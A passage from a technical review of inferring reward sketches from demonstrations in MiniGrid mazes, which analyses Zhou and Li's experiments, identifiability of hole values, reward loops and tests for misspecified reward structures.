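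They tested this in MultiRoom, a MiniGrid task where the agent only has to pass through two or three rooms to reach a goal. AIRL with 40 demonstrations from random layouts learned a poor reward. Its discriminator very quickly stopped making mistakes, a sign that it was recognising layouts. They then confined the agent to the same 40 layouts as the expert while learning the reward, so the discriminator could no longer use the layout to tell the agent from the expert. With this change, 40 demonstrations were enough to learn a reward that trained new agents to come close to the expert's performance across the full range of layouts.

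Zhou and Li gave GAIL and GAN-GCL only 10 demonstrations, in tasks harder than MultiRoom, and describe no such remedy. Their own method trains a neural reward of the same design on the same 10 demonstrations, so that network can overfit to layouts too. The sketch probably limits the effect of this overfitting, because it responds only to events and its five or eight holes are too few to store a layout.

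The methods also received unequal information. Zhou and Li used the same agent networks, reward networks and training settings for all of them, but the sketch also had an event detector. GAIL and GAN-GCL had to learn from the agent's view of the maze that unlocking a door matters, while the sketch's designer had already specified it. The failures show that this knowledge is valuable, but not that it has to be written as a program with holes.

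Two more baselines would help separate these effects. One is a neural reward that also receives the detector's output. The other is linear IRL over the same events, which neither paper reports. For Door-Key, this would mean removing the guard on closing the door, counting the five events and fitting one weight to each. If linear IRL did as well as the full method, the guards and the sampler would be unnecessary. KeyCorridor would be a more informative test, since its sketch depends heavily on guards that limit the reward for opening doors.

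Zhou and Li note in their 2022 conference slides that their rewards are fairly sparse, while the baselines use or generate dense ones. More frequent feedback to the agent therefore does not explain why the sketch outperformed the baselines.

### Do the inferred values matter?

To find out whether the demonstrations contribute anything, a designer can keep the sketch and its constraints but fill the holes with random permitted values. Zhou and Li tried three random assignments per task, always in larger mazes than the ones used for inference:

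| Maze | 2021 paper | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Door-Key, 16×16 | Faster than the default reward, slower than inferred values | Some learning, far below inferred values |
| KeyCorridor, four rows of rooms | Slower than the default reward | No learning |
| ObstructedMaze, nine rooms | Competitive early on, then performance tended to fall | Not reported |

The inferred values did better in every case. The ObstructedMaze result also shows that short tests can mislead, because a designer who stopped early would have judged the random values about as good as the inferred ones. The decline is consistent with the agents slowly discovering ways to earn reward without finishing the task, although Zhou and Li do not examine what those agents were doing.

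This test has two weaknesses. First, the values were not sampled evenly from the range the constraints permit. Zhou and Li produced them by training the sampler on the constraint penalty alone. This penalty has no further effect once the values satisfy the constraints, so many of them may lie close to the limits.

The constraints don't fix the overall size of the rewards, and Sestini and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is generally very sensitive to reward scale during training. A random assignment of values could fail because all its rewards are too small, even if their proportions are good. A fairer test would rescale each random assignment so that a demonstration earns the same total reward as it does under the inferred values.

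### How many demonstrations does it need?

Both papers cut the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1 in Door-Key and KeyCorridor, and the agent still needed about as many frames to reach an average return of 0.8. In 2022, Zhou and Li found that this remained roughly true when they removed or weakened the constraints.

On ObstructedMaze, the performance of Zhou and Li's 2021 algorithm hardly changed as the number of demonstrations was reduced to 6, but dropped sharply below that. The 2022 method reached a return of 0.7 with a single demonstration. The improvement may be because the newer method doesn't need whole-trajectory weights, which become unreliable in long episodes. But Zhou and Li did not run the two methods side by side, so other differences between the experiments could also be responsible.

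Even one demonstration can be very useful because a sketch ignores most of the details in it. An expert in Door-Key picks up the key once, unlocks the door once and reaches the goal once, without dropping the key or closing the door, so ten such demonstrations have the same average event counts as one. In ObstructedMaze, the number of boxes the expert opens and balls it moves varies with the layout, so a single demonstration may be unrepresentative.

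These flat curves could also mean that the demonstrations have little influence on the result. The random-value test is evidence against this, at least in KeyCorridor. A more direct control would be to run the same inference on bad demonstrations, such as episodes from an untrained agent. If the completed reward worked equally well, its performance would come from the sketch and constraints alone. Neither paper includes this control.

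### How much do the constraints contribute?

Zhou and Li also ran the inference without any constraints, and with the weaker list of sign constraints alone:

| Task and constraints | 2021 paper | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Door-Key, none | About as fast as PPO on the default reward | High return, but slower than with constraints |
| KeyCorridor, none | Not reported | No high return |
| ObstructedMaze, none | Not reported | No high return |
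| KeyCorridor, signs only | Faster than the default reward, but less stable than with the full list | Similar return to the full list, in fewer frames |
| ObstructedMaze, signs only | Not reported | Similar return to the full list |

Zhou and Li call the 2021 Door-Key result strong evidence for their algorithm because it found usable values from the demonstrations alone. That is fair, since five unconstrained numbers could easily have produced a reward loop. But agents trained with these values learned no faster than agents trained on the default reward, so the whole advantage in that experiment depended on the constraints.

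For KeyCorridor, the two papers reach different conclusions about the weaker list of constraints. Relational constraints made training more stable in the 2021 paper, but training was faster without them in the 2022 paper. Zhou and Li suggest that the constraints had excluded some good values. Both results could be true, since the inference methods differ and a faster run can also be less stable. The difference could also be ordinary variation between runs. A designer can reasonably start with the signs of the rewards and the constraints that rule out known loops, then test whether ranking the rewards further helps.

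### Does it work in larger mazes?

A designer who wants to reuse a reward has to train new agents on it with the hole values fixed. Zhou and Li did this in larger mazes:

| Task | Maze used for inference | Larger mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Door-Key | 8×8 | 16×16 |
| KeyCorridor | Three rows of small rooms | Three rows of larger rooms, 10×10 and 16×16 in total |
| ObstructedMaze | Two rooms | Nine rooms |

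Both papers report that, in all of these mazes, agents trained on the completed reward reached higher returns in fewer frames than agents trained on the default reward. The frame counts appear to cover only the new agents, so a designer who will use the reward only once should add the frames used to infer it.

The two main KeyCorridor tests are easier than their sizes suggest. In a MiniGrid maze name such as KeyCorridorS6R3, S is the size of each room and R is the number of rows. All the mazes in the main tests have three rows, so the larger mazes have larger rooms but not more of them. Keeping the number of rooms constant suits a sketch whose hole values fix how many door openings can earn a reward.

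The random-value test used a maze with four rows, and therefore more rooms to search. The inferred reward was still the fastest there in 2021, but in 2022 it needed about as many frames as the default reward. This is a single comparison, but it fits Zhou and Li's expectation that the reward will carry over only if the number of doors does not change much.

ObstructedMaze is the stronger test of transfer because the number of rooms rises from two to nine. But in 2022, Zhou and Li had several versions of the sketch and selected one for the large maze. The version that did best in the small maze did worse than the others in the large one. If they chose after seeing the large-maze results, the reported performance is somewhat optimistic, and a third maze would have given a cleaner test.

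None of these experiments changes the rules of the task. In all of them, keys open doors, actions have deterministic outcomes, and the detector recognises every event.

### Structure or demonstrations?

Put together, the tests on random values and constraints give a rough answer to the question of where the success comes from:

| | Random values | Values inferred from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
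| With constraints | Door-Key: better than the default reward. KeyCorridor: worse than the default reward | Better than the default reward in nearly every test |
| Without constraints | Not reported | Door-Key: learns, but more slowly than with constraints. KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze: fails |

In Door-Key, the designer's structure and constraints are enough to beat the default reward, and the demonstrations improve the reward further. In KeyCorridor, neither the constraints nor the demonstrations are enough alone. The smallest combination that worked there was the sketch, the signs of the holes and one demonstration. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhou and Li tested random values in large mazes and removed constraints in small ones.

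Most of the information therefore comes from the designer, who supplies the events, their order, the limits on repeated rewards and usually whether each reward is positive or negative. The demonstrations supply the reward amounts. These amounts can determine whether an agent learns at all, but there are only five to twelve of them, and a designer might also find good values by hand.

### Evidence from outside these mazes

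As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication by another group and no published use of the method outside MiniGrid. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines have no holes to fill from demonstrations, so their results are not evidence for or against Zhou and Li's.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, describes several later robotics systems in which a model writes the reward code. The one most similar to a reward sketch is ELEMENTAL, which applies IRL to features written by a vision-language model. The survey warns that such programs depend on reliable access to the state of the environment. If the available variables miss something important, a program can run exactly as written and still reward the wrong behaviour. MiniGrid cannot test for this problem because its simulator reports every key and door correctly.

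### Two tests missing from the papers

A good reward should give higher returns to expert behaviour than to worse behaviour, even when the expert behaviour wasn't used in the inference. The designer can test this by holding back some demonstrations and counting how often each one scores higher than worse behaviour in the same layout, such as failed episodes from early in training. The comparison is needed because little can be learned from the demonstrations' returns alone. In Door-Key, for any given hole values, all direct demonstrations earn the same undiscounted return because they trigger the same events. A reward of zero everywhere fails the test because it produces only ties.

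Edited demonstrations make this test more precise and require no training. For example, inserting a drop and a second pick-up of the key into a successful Door-Key episode, before the agent unlocks the door, changes the undiscounted return by ?4 + ?5. If the return increases, the reward contains a loop, and the agent can collect more reward by repeating the drop and pick-up.

The other missing test is a search for behaviour that outscores the expert. Zhou and Li build this condition into their 2022 definition of a solution:

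average R over the demonstrations ≥ average R under π, for every policy π

where R is the return under the completed reward. Their algorithm does not enforce the condition directly, and their curves show only the default reward, so readers cannot tell whether the inferred rewards meet it. Neither paper prints the inferred hole values either, which would have allowed readers to check for loops themselves.

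The condition can catch faults that a success rate misses. Under the hand-set Door-Key reward that contained a loop, an agent that repeatedly drops and picks up the key before finishing still reaches the goal. Only comparing its score with the expert's shows that the agent earns more reward by wasting time.

Training an agent on the completed reward is one way to search for trajectories that score higher than the expert's, but an agent that finds none may have explored too little. In a small maze, a planner can search exhaustively. An 8×8 Door-Key layout has at most 36 positions for the agent, 4 directions, 37 places for the key (including the agent's hand) and 3 states of the door. That makes fewer than 16,000 combinations, although counters in the guards and a time limit increase the total.

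An agent can outscore the expert even when the reward is correct, because the expert may have closed a door unnecessarily or taken a longer route that discounting penalises. Someone has to watch the highest-scoring episodes to find out whether the reward is at fault.

### A short test protocol

1. Before running the inference, set aside a few demonstrations and at least one larger maze. Do not use them to choose between sketches.

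2. Fix the inferred values and write them down. Check them against every constraint, and add up the rewards for each sequence of events that the agent can repeat.

3. Compare the held-out demonstrations with failed and edited episodes in the same layouts. Investigate every case where the demonstration does not score higher.

4. Train new agents from scratch on the fixed reward, with at least five random seeds. Train the same number on the default reward with the same algorithm and frame limit. Report the success rate and episode length separately.

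5. Repeat step 4 with random permitted values, rescaled as described above, and with linear IRL over the same events. If either does as well as the inferred reward, use the simpler method.

6. Search for behaviour that scores higher than the expert's. Use a planner if the maze is small enough. Otherwise, train several agents for much longer than the task seems to need, including some with an exploration bonus, and watch their best episodes.

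7. Run the final reward in the maze set aside in step 1. Include a change in the number of rooms or doors as well as their size if the reward will have to cope with one.

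## Recognising when demonstrations leave holes undetermined

Inference assigns a number to every hole, even when the demonstrations don't contain enough information to determine it. When several hole assignments explain the same demonstrations equally well, the reward is only partially identifiable. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one. In Door-Key, a designer can work out by hand which assignments fit.

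### Moving reward between stages

Suppose an agent reaches the goal after dropping the key d times before unlocking the door and incurring n penalties for closing it. It must have picked up the key d + 1 times, so its undiscounted return is

R = (?1 + ?2 + ?4) + d·(?4 + ?5) + n·?3

The five holes affect this return mainly through three quantities: the total for a clean run, the gain or loss from one extra drop and pick-up, and the penalty for closing the door. Finished episodes therefore contain almost no information about how to divide the clean-run total among the key, the door and the goal.

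For any numbers a and b, a designer can add a to the reward for picking up the key, −a to dropping it, b − a to unlocking the door and −b to reaching the goal. The changes cancel in every finished episode:

| Change | Pick up key | Drop key | Unlock door | Reach goal | Clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| a = −0.5, b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 0, b = 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 |
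| a = 0, b = 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |

This is potential shaping, where the agent earns the change in potential at each event. The potential is 0 at the start, a while the agent holds the key, b once the door is unlocked, and 0 at the goal. The changes sum to zero only if the episode ends at the same potential it started with. An agent that runs out of time while holding the key keeps an extra a, and one that runs out of time after unlocking the door keeps an extra b.

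Unfinished episodes can therefore help to determine a and b. But successful experts never produce them, so under the exponential model the demonstrations become more probable when unfinished episodes earn less. This favours lower values of a and b, which shift reward from the early stages towards the goal. A designer who wrote the sketch because the default reward was too sparse usually wants the opposite. In the earlier calculation with three trajectories, b has no effect because no trajectory ends between the door and the goal.

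Two details of the sketch narrow the ambiguity slightly. First, the unlocking reward limits how many door closings are penalised. With ?3 = −0.1, raising ?2 from 0.5 to 0.75 increases that number from five to seven, but an expert is unlikely to close the door often enough to reveal the difference. Second, with discounting, exact shaping would require a small penalty on every step while the agent holds the key, but the sketch fixes the reward on those steps at 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a = 0.5, an agent that carries the key for 20 steps avoids penalties worth about 0.09, discounted to the moment it picks up the key.

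### The size of the rewards

The three-trajectory calculation gave a probability of 0.74 for finishing the task when the penalty for dropping the key was 0.5. Doubling every value raises this to 0.94, and multiplying every value by five raises it above 0.999. If all the demonstrations are perfect, larger values always fit better, so there is no best size.

This changes if the expert does nothing in one demonstration out of ten. The likelihood is then highest at about 1.6 times the original values. The size of the inferred rewards therefore depends on how often the expert fails, which has little to do with how much the task matters.

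*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this for the usual models of a noisy expert. If an inference method assumes the wrong amount of noise, it learns the right reward multiplied by a positive constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

A designer can remove this ambiguity by fixing the goal reward at 1 and estimating the expert's reliability separately, as β in P(τ) ∝ exp(β·R(τ)). Fixing the goal reward also rules out the all-zero assignment. Rescaling does not affect the guards. With perfect demonstrations, β still grows without limit, but the completed reward no longer grows with it.

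### Events the expert never triggers

An expert who never drops the key provides no direct evidence about ?5, since d is 0 in every demonstration. In the three-trajectory example, the hole matters only through the alternatives, and larger penalties soon make little difference:

| Reward for dropping the key | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of finishing | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

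Ten demonstrations are only 1.1 times as probable with a penalty of 5 as with a penalty of 2. They show that the penalty should not be small, but barely indicate how large it should be.

Zhou and Li's algorithms get even this limited evidence only from the agent's own episodes. If the agent stops dropping the key soon after training begins, later rounds add almost no evidence about ?5. If an event cannot happen in the training maze, its hole stays undetermined throughout training.

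### What unlimited data could settle

More demonstrations of the same kind do not solve the problem. Skalse and Abate study the ideal case in which the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. If the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model, with a known amount of noise, two rewards lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by two changes:

- potential shaping
- redistribution among outcomes, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward

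An expert who always acts optimally reveals less about the reward, because the demonstrations show which actions are best in each state but usually not how the reward ranks imperfect policies.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the same ambiguity for rewards that depend only on the state and action. Every reward that fits the policy π has the form

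r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

where λ is the amount of noise, E averages over the next state s′, and v can be any function of the state. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers and the policy determines n(k − 1) of them, so n remain free. An 8×8 Door-Key layout with 16,000 states and seven actions would need 112,000 numbers. Unlimited demonstrations would still leave 16,000 free.

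A sketch removes most of this freedom because it gives an event the same reward wherever it happens and gives uneventful steps 0. In the Door-Key sketch, only the shifts a and b remain, and discounting makes even those approximate.

However, Zhou and Li's 2022 method fits the holes to a neural target that ideally equals log π(a|s). Cao and colleagues' formula gives this reward when λ = 1 and v = 0 everywhere. The method therefore gives a and b particular values without evidence that they are better than others.

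Redistribution among outcomes is less of a concern in MiniGrid, where each action has only one possible result. It could change only the rewards for results that never occur. In an environment with random outcomes, a sketch can have this ambiguity if two of its events are alternative results of the same action.

### When the maze changes

Under the maximum causal entropy model, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the training environment because every reward that fits ranks all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate show that this guarantee fails if the effect of an action changes in even one state, or if the discount factor changes in an environment where actions matter. If the reward can take any form, some rewards that fit the original behaviour perfectly are as wrong as possible in the new setting.

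One example is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right ends up to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for each outcome. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching values for the other directions, the two rewards lead to the same behaviour. On a grid that is not slippery, the first reward favours moving right and the second favours moving left.

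A similar problem can arise in Door-Key. Take the first two assignments in the shaping table, which give 0.5 and 0 for picking up the key. In the training maze, both make the fastest route to the goal the best plan. Now suppose the door starts open in a new maze. The agent can reach the goal in 10 steps, or pick up the useless key at step 10 and reach the goal at step 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

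| Plan | Return if the key earns 0.5 | Return if the key earns 0 | Largest loss compared with the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Fetch the key first | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

An agent trained on the first assignment would fetch the key, and one trained on the second would ignore it.

Skalse and Abate's worst case applies to unrestricted rewards, and they note that restricting the permitted rewards can avoid it. A sketch imposes such a restriction, but this helps only if the right reward is among its completions.

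### Reporting more than the mean

Zhou and Li's algorithms return the means of the sampler's distribution, which can mislead when several assignments fit the demonstrations, because the average of two assignments that fit may not fit. In the earlier door-closing example, penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 reduce the agent's total reward by the same amount, but their mean reduces it by less.

The sampler's variances do not solve this, because its Gaussian distribution has no correlations between holes. Suppose the data determine the sum of two holes to within a standard deviation of 0.1, while each hole has a prior standard deviation of 1. The true uncertainty about each hole is then about 0.7, but a Gaussian without correlations settles at about 0.1, making both holes look well determined when only their sum is.

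A designer can learn more by repeating the inference from different starting values and keeping every assignment that fits about equally well. Shifting the values by a and b, as in the shaping table, is a check that needs less computation. If the fit hardly changes, the demonstrations have not determined how to divide the reward between stages.

Wide uncertainty matters only if it affects what the designer wants to do with the reward. Lazzati and Metelli propose computing the loss from each possible choice under every reward that fits the demonstrations, then making the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the intended use. It is 0.09 in the open-door maze, considering only the two plans and two assignments above.

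The method would therefore send the agent to fetch the key even if it were useless, because ignoring a key worth 0.5 would lose more reward than fetching a useless one. This limits the possible loss but does not show which assignment is right. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles a narrower problem, estimating how strongly a reward favours one policy over another, and they tested it only in a small illustrative experiment.

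### Training against many rewards

Zhou and Li later applied a similar idea to training agents. *PAGAR* introduced the method, Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward. Zhou and Li (2024) develop the argument behind it in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish data alignment, where a reward fits the demonstrations, from task alignment, where it ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, and a reward can have the first without the second.

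PAGAR keeps a set of candidate rewards under which the expert scores within a chosen margin of the best policy. It then looks for a policy π that solves

minimise over π: max over r of [max over π′ of U_r(π′) − U_r(π)]

where U_r(π) is the expected return of π under reward r. The difference in brackets is the regret, or how much the agent loses by following π instead of the best policy for r.

Each round of training has three steps:

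1. An agent called the antagonist trains on the current reward, to estimate the best possible return.
2. The protagonist, the agent that the method will eventually return, trains on the same reward using episodes from both agents.
3. The reward changes to widen the gap between the two agents, with a penalty if the expert's score falls too far.

Zhou and Li tested this in a 6×6 Door-Key maze with neural rewards, using 10 demonstrations and then one. PAGAR needed fewer interactions to train good agents than GAIL and its variant VAIL, the imitation methods it built on. They also trained agents in mazes with two or three barriers, or with four rooms, using 10 demonstrations from a MiniGrid task with only one barrier to cross. PAGAR again did better than GAIL and VAIL, and also better than IQ-Learn, an imitation method that does not explicitly learn a reward.

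These results support training against several rewards when the maze changes, but they do not show that it would work for sketches. PAGAR's theoretical guarantees hold only if the candidate set contains task-aligned rewards and some policy has low regret under every reward in the set. The designer also has to choose the margin. A very tight one reduces the method to ordinary IRL, while a very loose one admits rewards that no single policy can satisfy.

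PAGAR returns a policy, so a designer who wants a reusable reward still has to choose one. A sketch would make the candidate set easier to inspect, because each candidate is a short list of hole values. Combining PAGAR with sketches appears to be untested.

### Adding constraints and changing the environment

Symbolic constraints can settle what the demonstrations leave open only if they restrict the undetermined quantities. The constraint ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 prevents a reward loop but places no limit on a or b, since a cancels in the sum. The rankings between milestones do limit them. If a is 0, requiring the reward for the key to be no more than the reward for the door, and the reward for the door to be no more than the reward for the goal, restricts b to between 0 and 0.25.

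Such limits also reduce the harm from a change in discounting. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, moving an amount X between an earlier and a later reward has no effect under the original discount factor γ₁, but changes the value of the earlier action by (γ₁ − γ₂)·X under a new factor γ₂. Without a limit on X, this change could be any size. If X is 0.25 and the discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the change is only 0.01.

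However, the designer sets the limits, so they are only as good as the designer's judgement. An inferred value that lies exactly on a limit is suspect, because the constraint alone may have determined it.

Demonstrations from different environments can help determine holes that demonstrations from one environment leave open. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an expert with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant. A sketch also removes this constant by fixing the reward for uneventful steps at 0. The theorem assumes exact knowledge of the expert's policy in both settings, so it does not show how many demonstrations a designer would need.

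Moving the key and door, as MiniGrid already does in every episode, isn't enough to determine the holes for Door-Key, because the expert still has to complete the same stages in the same order. Mazes where the door starts open would be more informative. In the example above, if the goal is worth 1 and an optimal expert skips a key that would add 10 steps, the reward for picking up the key can be at most about 0.1.

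That evidence would also remove most of the early reward that makes the sketch useful for training. A designer could keep this early reward by adding a guard that rewards picking up the key only while the door is locked. The expert's choice in the open-door maze would then be consistent with a larger reward for the key.

### Asking for the missing information

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to find underspecified parts of a reward automatically. Their rewards are weighted sums of features. Their method, ASQ, assumes that a person controls the features they attend to, so those features should vary less between demonstrations than the ones the person neglects.

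ASQ compares each feature's variance with its variance in simulations where a demonstrator either attends to that feature or ignores it. ASQ then uses Bayesian inference to select the most likely set of neglected features, and the robot names them and asks for new demonstrations. When the robot learns the reward, it gives more weight to the original demonstrations for features people were already controlling, and to the new ones for features it asked about.

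In simulation, a robot arm had to carry a coffee cup upright, close to the table and away from a laptop and a person. It started with 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of these four features, then received up to five more. ASQ generally needed fewer extra demonstrations to recover the reward than asking about random features did, and it came close to a version that was given the missing features. When four irrelevant objects were added, a language model first removed the irrelevant features, and ASQ matched or beat the random methods.

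Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions:

| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward score |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

These changes are small, since a score of 1 corresponds to the full range of rewards among the test trajectories. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test whether ASQ can find neglected features in real people's demonstrations.

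Most of the measured benefit came from the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the explanation changed the score by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When every condition used the same weighting, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. But the explanation justifies the weighting, since the robot can only assume that people attended to a feature if it asked them to.

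This variance test would miss the ambiguity in Door-Key. Clean demonstrations all have the same event counts, so ASQ would tend to treat those events as well specified, although the data cannot separate their rewards. For a sketch, it is better to list the event counts for each demonstration and look for events that always occur together. If two counts are equal in every demonstration, the designer needs an episode in which they differ.

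The expert could also compare unfinished episodes. Lazzati and Metelli treat a preference between two trajectories as a constraint on the reward, like a demonstration. Suppose the expert prefers an episode that runs out of time with the agent holding the key to one where the agent never touched it. The reward for picking up the key must then be at least 0. If the expert also prefers running out of time just after unlocking the door to running out of time with the key in hand, the reward for unlocking must be at least 0 too. These preferences restrict a and b, which successful demonstrations leave undetermined.

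## Finding and repairing wrong assumptions in the fixed structure

Inference can only choose among the completed rewards that a sketch allows. If none of them describes what the expert wanted, it still returns the one that best fits the demonstrations, and the designer has to notice that the fit is not good enough.

### A missing event

Suppose an expert steers a robot across a room to a goal. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses a carpet, while a detour around the carpet takes 10. The robot's wheels are dirty, so the expert takes the detour in every demonstration. The designer did not think of the carpet, so the sketch contains only a reward G for reaching the goal and a penalty c for each step.

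If these are the only two routes, their returns are G − 10c and G − 6c. The maximum entropy model then gives

P(detour) = exp(G − 10c) / (exp(G − 10c) + exp(G − 6c)) = 1 / (1 + exp(4c))

The goal reward cancels, so only c matters. Any positive c makes the detour less likely than the direct route. If the designer requires c ≥ 0, the best fit is c = 0, which gives the detour a probability of 0.5. An agent trained on this reward with ordinary discounting will drive over the carpet because that route reaches the goal sooner.

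With a carpet penalty of 3 and c set to 0.1, the detour has a return of G − 1 and the direct route has a return of G − 3.6, so the detour's probability rises to 0.93.

The designer could have noticed the problem without knowing about the carpet. The hole c is stuck at its limit, although each step should carry a penalty. More data does not improve the fit either, since the sketch still gives each new demonstration a probability of 0.5 whether there are ten or a thousand. Adding the carpet penalty to the sketch makes ten demonstrations about 500 times as probable.

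The constraint on c makes the failure visible. Without it, c could be −1, which gives the detour a probability of 0.98 and fits better than the sketch with the carpet penalty. The completed reward would then give the robot a positive reward for every step, so the robot would do best by never arriving.

A more varied set of demonstrations can hide the problem. If three quarters of the rooms have no carpet and the expert takes the 6-step route there, the best fit becomes c ≈ 0.27, a plausible value well away from the limit. The model gives the long route a probability of 0.25 in every room, so the expert looks a little careless. Checking the fit room by room shows that every long route comes from a room with a carpet.

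Counting events that the sketch ignores also helps reveal wrong assumptions. When the reward is a weighted sum, maximum entropy inference matches the predicted event counts to the expert's wherever the constraints allow, so agreement on the events in the sketch is weak evidence that the sketch is right. In the original example, the sketch ignores carpet crossings. The fitted model predicts that the robot crosses the carpet in half of all episodes, but the expert never does.

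### Six kinds of wrong assumption

| Wrong assumption | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An event is missing | The carpet | A related hole moves to its limit, or the expert looks careless |
| A detector is unreliable | A carpet detector fails along one wall | Demonstrations look fine because the expert never crosses there, but a trained agent learns to |
| The stages are in the wrong order | The Door-Key reward machine rewards the goal only after the agent has unlocked the door | If the door starts open, an expert who walks straight to the goal earns 0 |
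| An amount is constant where context matters | Every door opening in KeyCorridor earns the same reward | The agent opens doors instead of getting on with the task |
| A constraint excludes good values | The penalty for dropping an unused key must be at least as large as the reward for finding it, in a maze where the agent has to put the key down | Necessary actions look like mistakes |
| The model of the demonstrator is wrong | The expert opens doors to search for a key, but the inference assumes the expert knew where it was | Opening doors looks valuable in itself |

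A designer can find some of these faults before inference by running every demonstration through the reward machine and checking that it finishes in the end state. If a successful demonstration does not, the order of stages is wrong. To check the detectors, someone has to compare the events they report with what actually happened, in the agent's episodes as well as the expert's, because experts rarely visit situations where an agent could gain reward by exploiting a gap in a detector.

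A designer can test a constraint by removing it and repeating the inference. If the inferred value moves past the old limit and agents trained with it do at least as well, the constraint was probably too strict. This may have happened in KeyCorridor, where inference needed fewer frames with only the sign constraints than with the full list of constraints.

### Two cases from the published mazes

The limit on rewarded door openings in KeyCorridor should depend on context. In the earlier example, the limit is three whatever the size of the maze, so the reward suits only mazes with a similar number of doors.

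The sketch itself could adjust the limit. If a new maze has twice as many doors, halving the values for opening and closing changes the condition from 1 − 0.3n > 0 to 1 − 0.15n > 0. Six openings then earn a reward instead of three, still leaving 0.4 for finding the key. A program could do this by dividing both values by the number of doors, if it has access to that number.

In ObstructedMaze, a structure that looks right in one maze can be a poor choice in another. Zhou and Li (2022) compared three reward machines for this task. One contained the hindsight block, which reassigns the rewards for search actions after each unlocking.

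| Machine | Hindsight block | Extra limit | Two rooms | Nine rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM1 | Yes | None | Best | Worse than both others |
| SRM2 | No | Total reward for opening and unlocking doors stops at ?2 | Worse than SRM1 | Better than SRM1 |
| SRM3 | No | None | Worse than SRM1 | Better than SRM1 |

Zhou and Li suggest that the block makes the reward too sparse in the large maze. This is plausible because the block leaves rewards for at most four earlier actions per unlocked door, however many boxes, balls and keys the agent handled. With more rooms to search, a larger share of useful exploration probably goes unrewarded.

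The comparison is inconclusive because Zhou and Li inferred separate hole values for each machine. A cleaner test would use the same values in SRM1 and SRM3, or let the block keep half of each provisional reward. In 2021, Zhou and Li used a sketch with the same kind of block in a large maze of nine rooms, and agents trained on it still learned faster than agents trained on the default reward.

Only training agents in the larger maze revealed the problem with SRM1. None of the warning signs from the carpet example would have exposed it, because SRM1 did best in the maze used for inference, and demonstrations from two rooms contain no information about how sparse its rewards become in nine rooms.

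### Low confidence as a warning

A robot can also estimate how well its available rewards explain a person's behaviour. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do this with the reliability parameter β in P(τ) ∝ exp(β·R(τ)). They infer β together with the reward weights, whereas most methods fix it in advance. If β is low for every set of weights, the person's behaviour looks almost random to the robot, which suggests that the reward is missing something.

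In the carpet example, fixing c at 0.1 makes the probability of the detour 1/(1 + exp(0.4β)). The best estimate of β is then 0, even though the expert was perfectly consistent.

The scale of the reward has to stay fixed for this to work. Bobu and colleagues fix it by requiring the weight vector to have length 1. A sketch could fix the goal reward instead.

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward had three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which no feature measured, confidence was low for all weights.

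Two other cases were less clear. With a different starting position, some people who were avoiding their own bodies also stayed clear of the laptop, so the method inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. In the other case, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the ideal movement was to drop straight down to the table and stay there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. Combining all 12 demonstrations recovered the correct weights.

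Low confidence can therefore come from a missing event, a badly defined one or a clumsy expert. Confidence can also be high for the wrong event, if that event happens to accompany the one the expert cares about. If the carpet always lies beside a window, a penalty for going near the window explains the detours as well as a penalty for stepping on the carpet. To tell the two apart, the designer needs demonstrations in a room where the carpet isn't beside a window.

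Bobu and colleagues also tested whether estimating β helps when a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm. Another 12 people made corrections that the robot's features either covered or did not. With a fixed β, the robot changed its weights after every push, including weights unrelated to the problem. Estimating β significantly reduced the resulting errors when the relevant feature was missing (p = 0.001) and made no significant difference when it was present. It reduced the errors by making the robot mostly ignore pushes its features could not explain, so the robot still did not learn what the person wanted.

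The same test needs a benchmark when applied to a sketch, because even a correct Door-Key sketch does not distinguish a direct walk from an aimless one. The designer should compare β across several sketches, or across mazes with the same sketch, instead of looking for a particular value.

### Wrong assumptions about the expert's options

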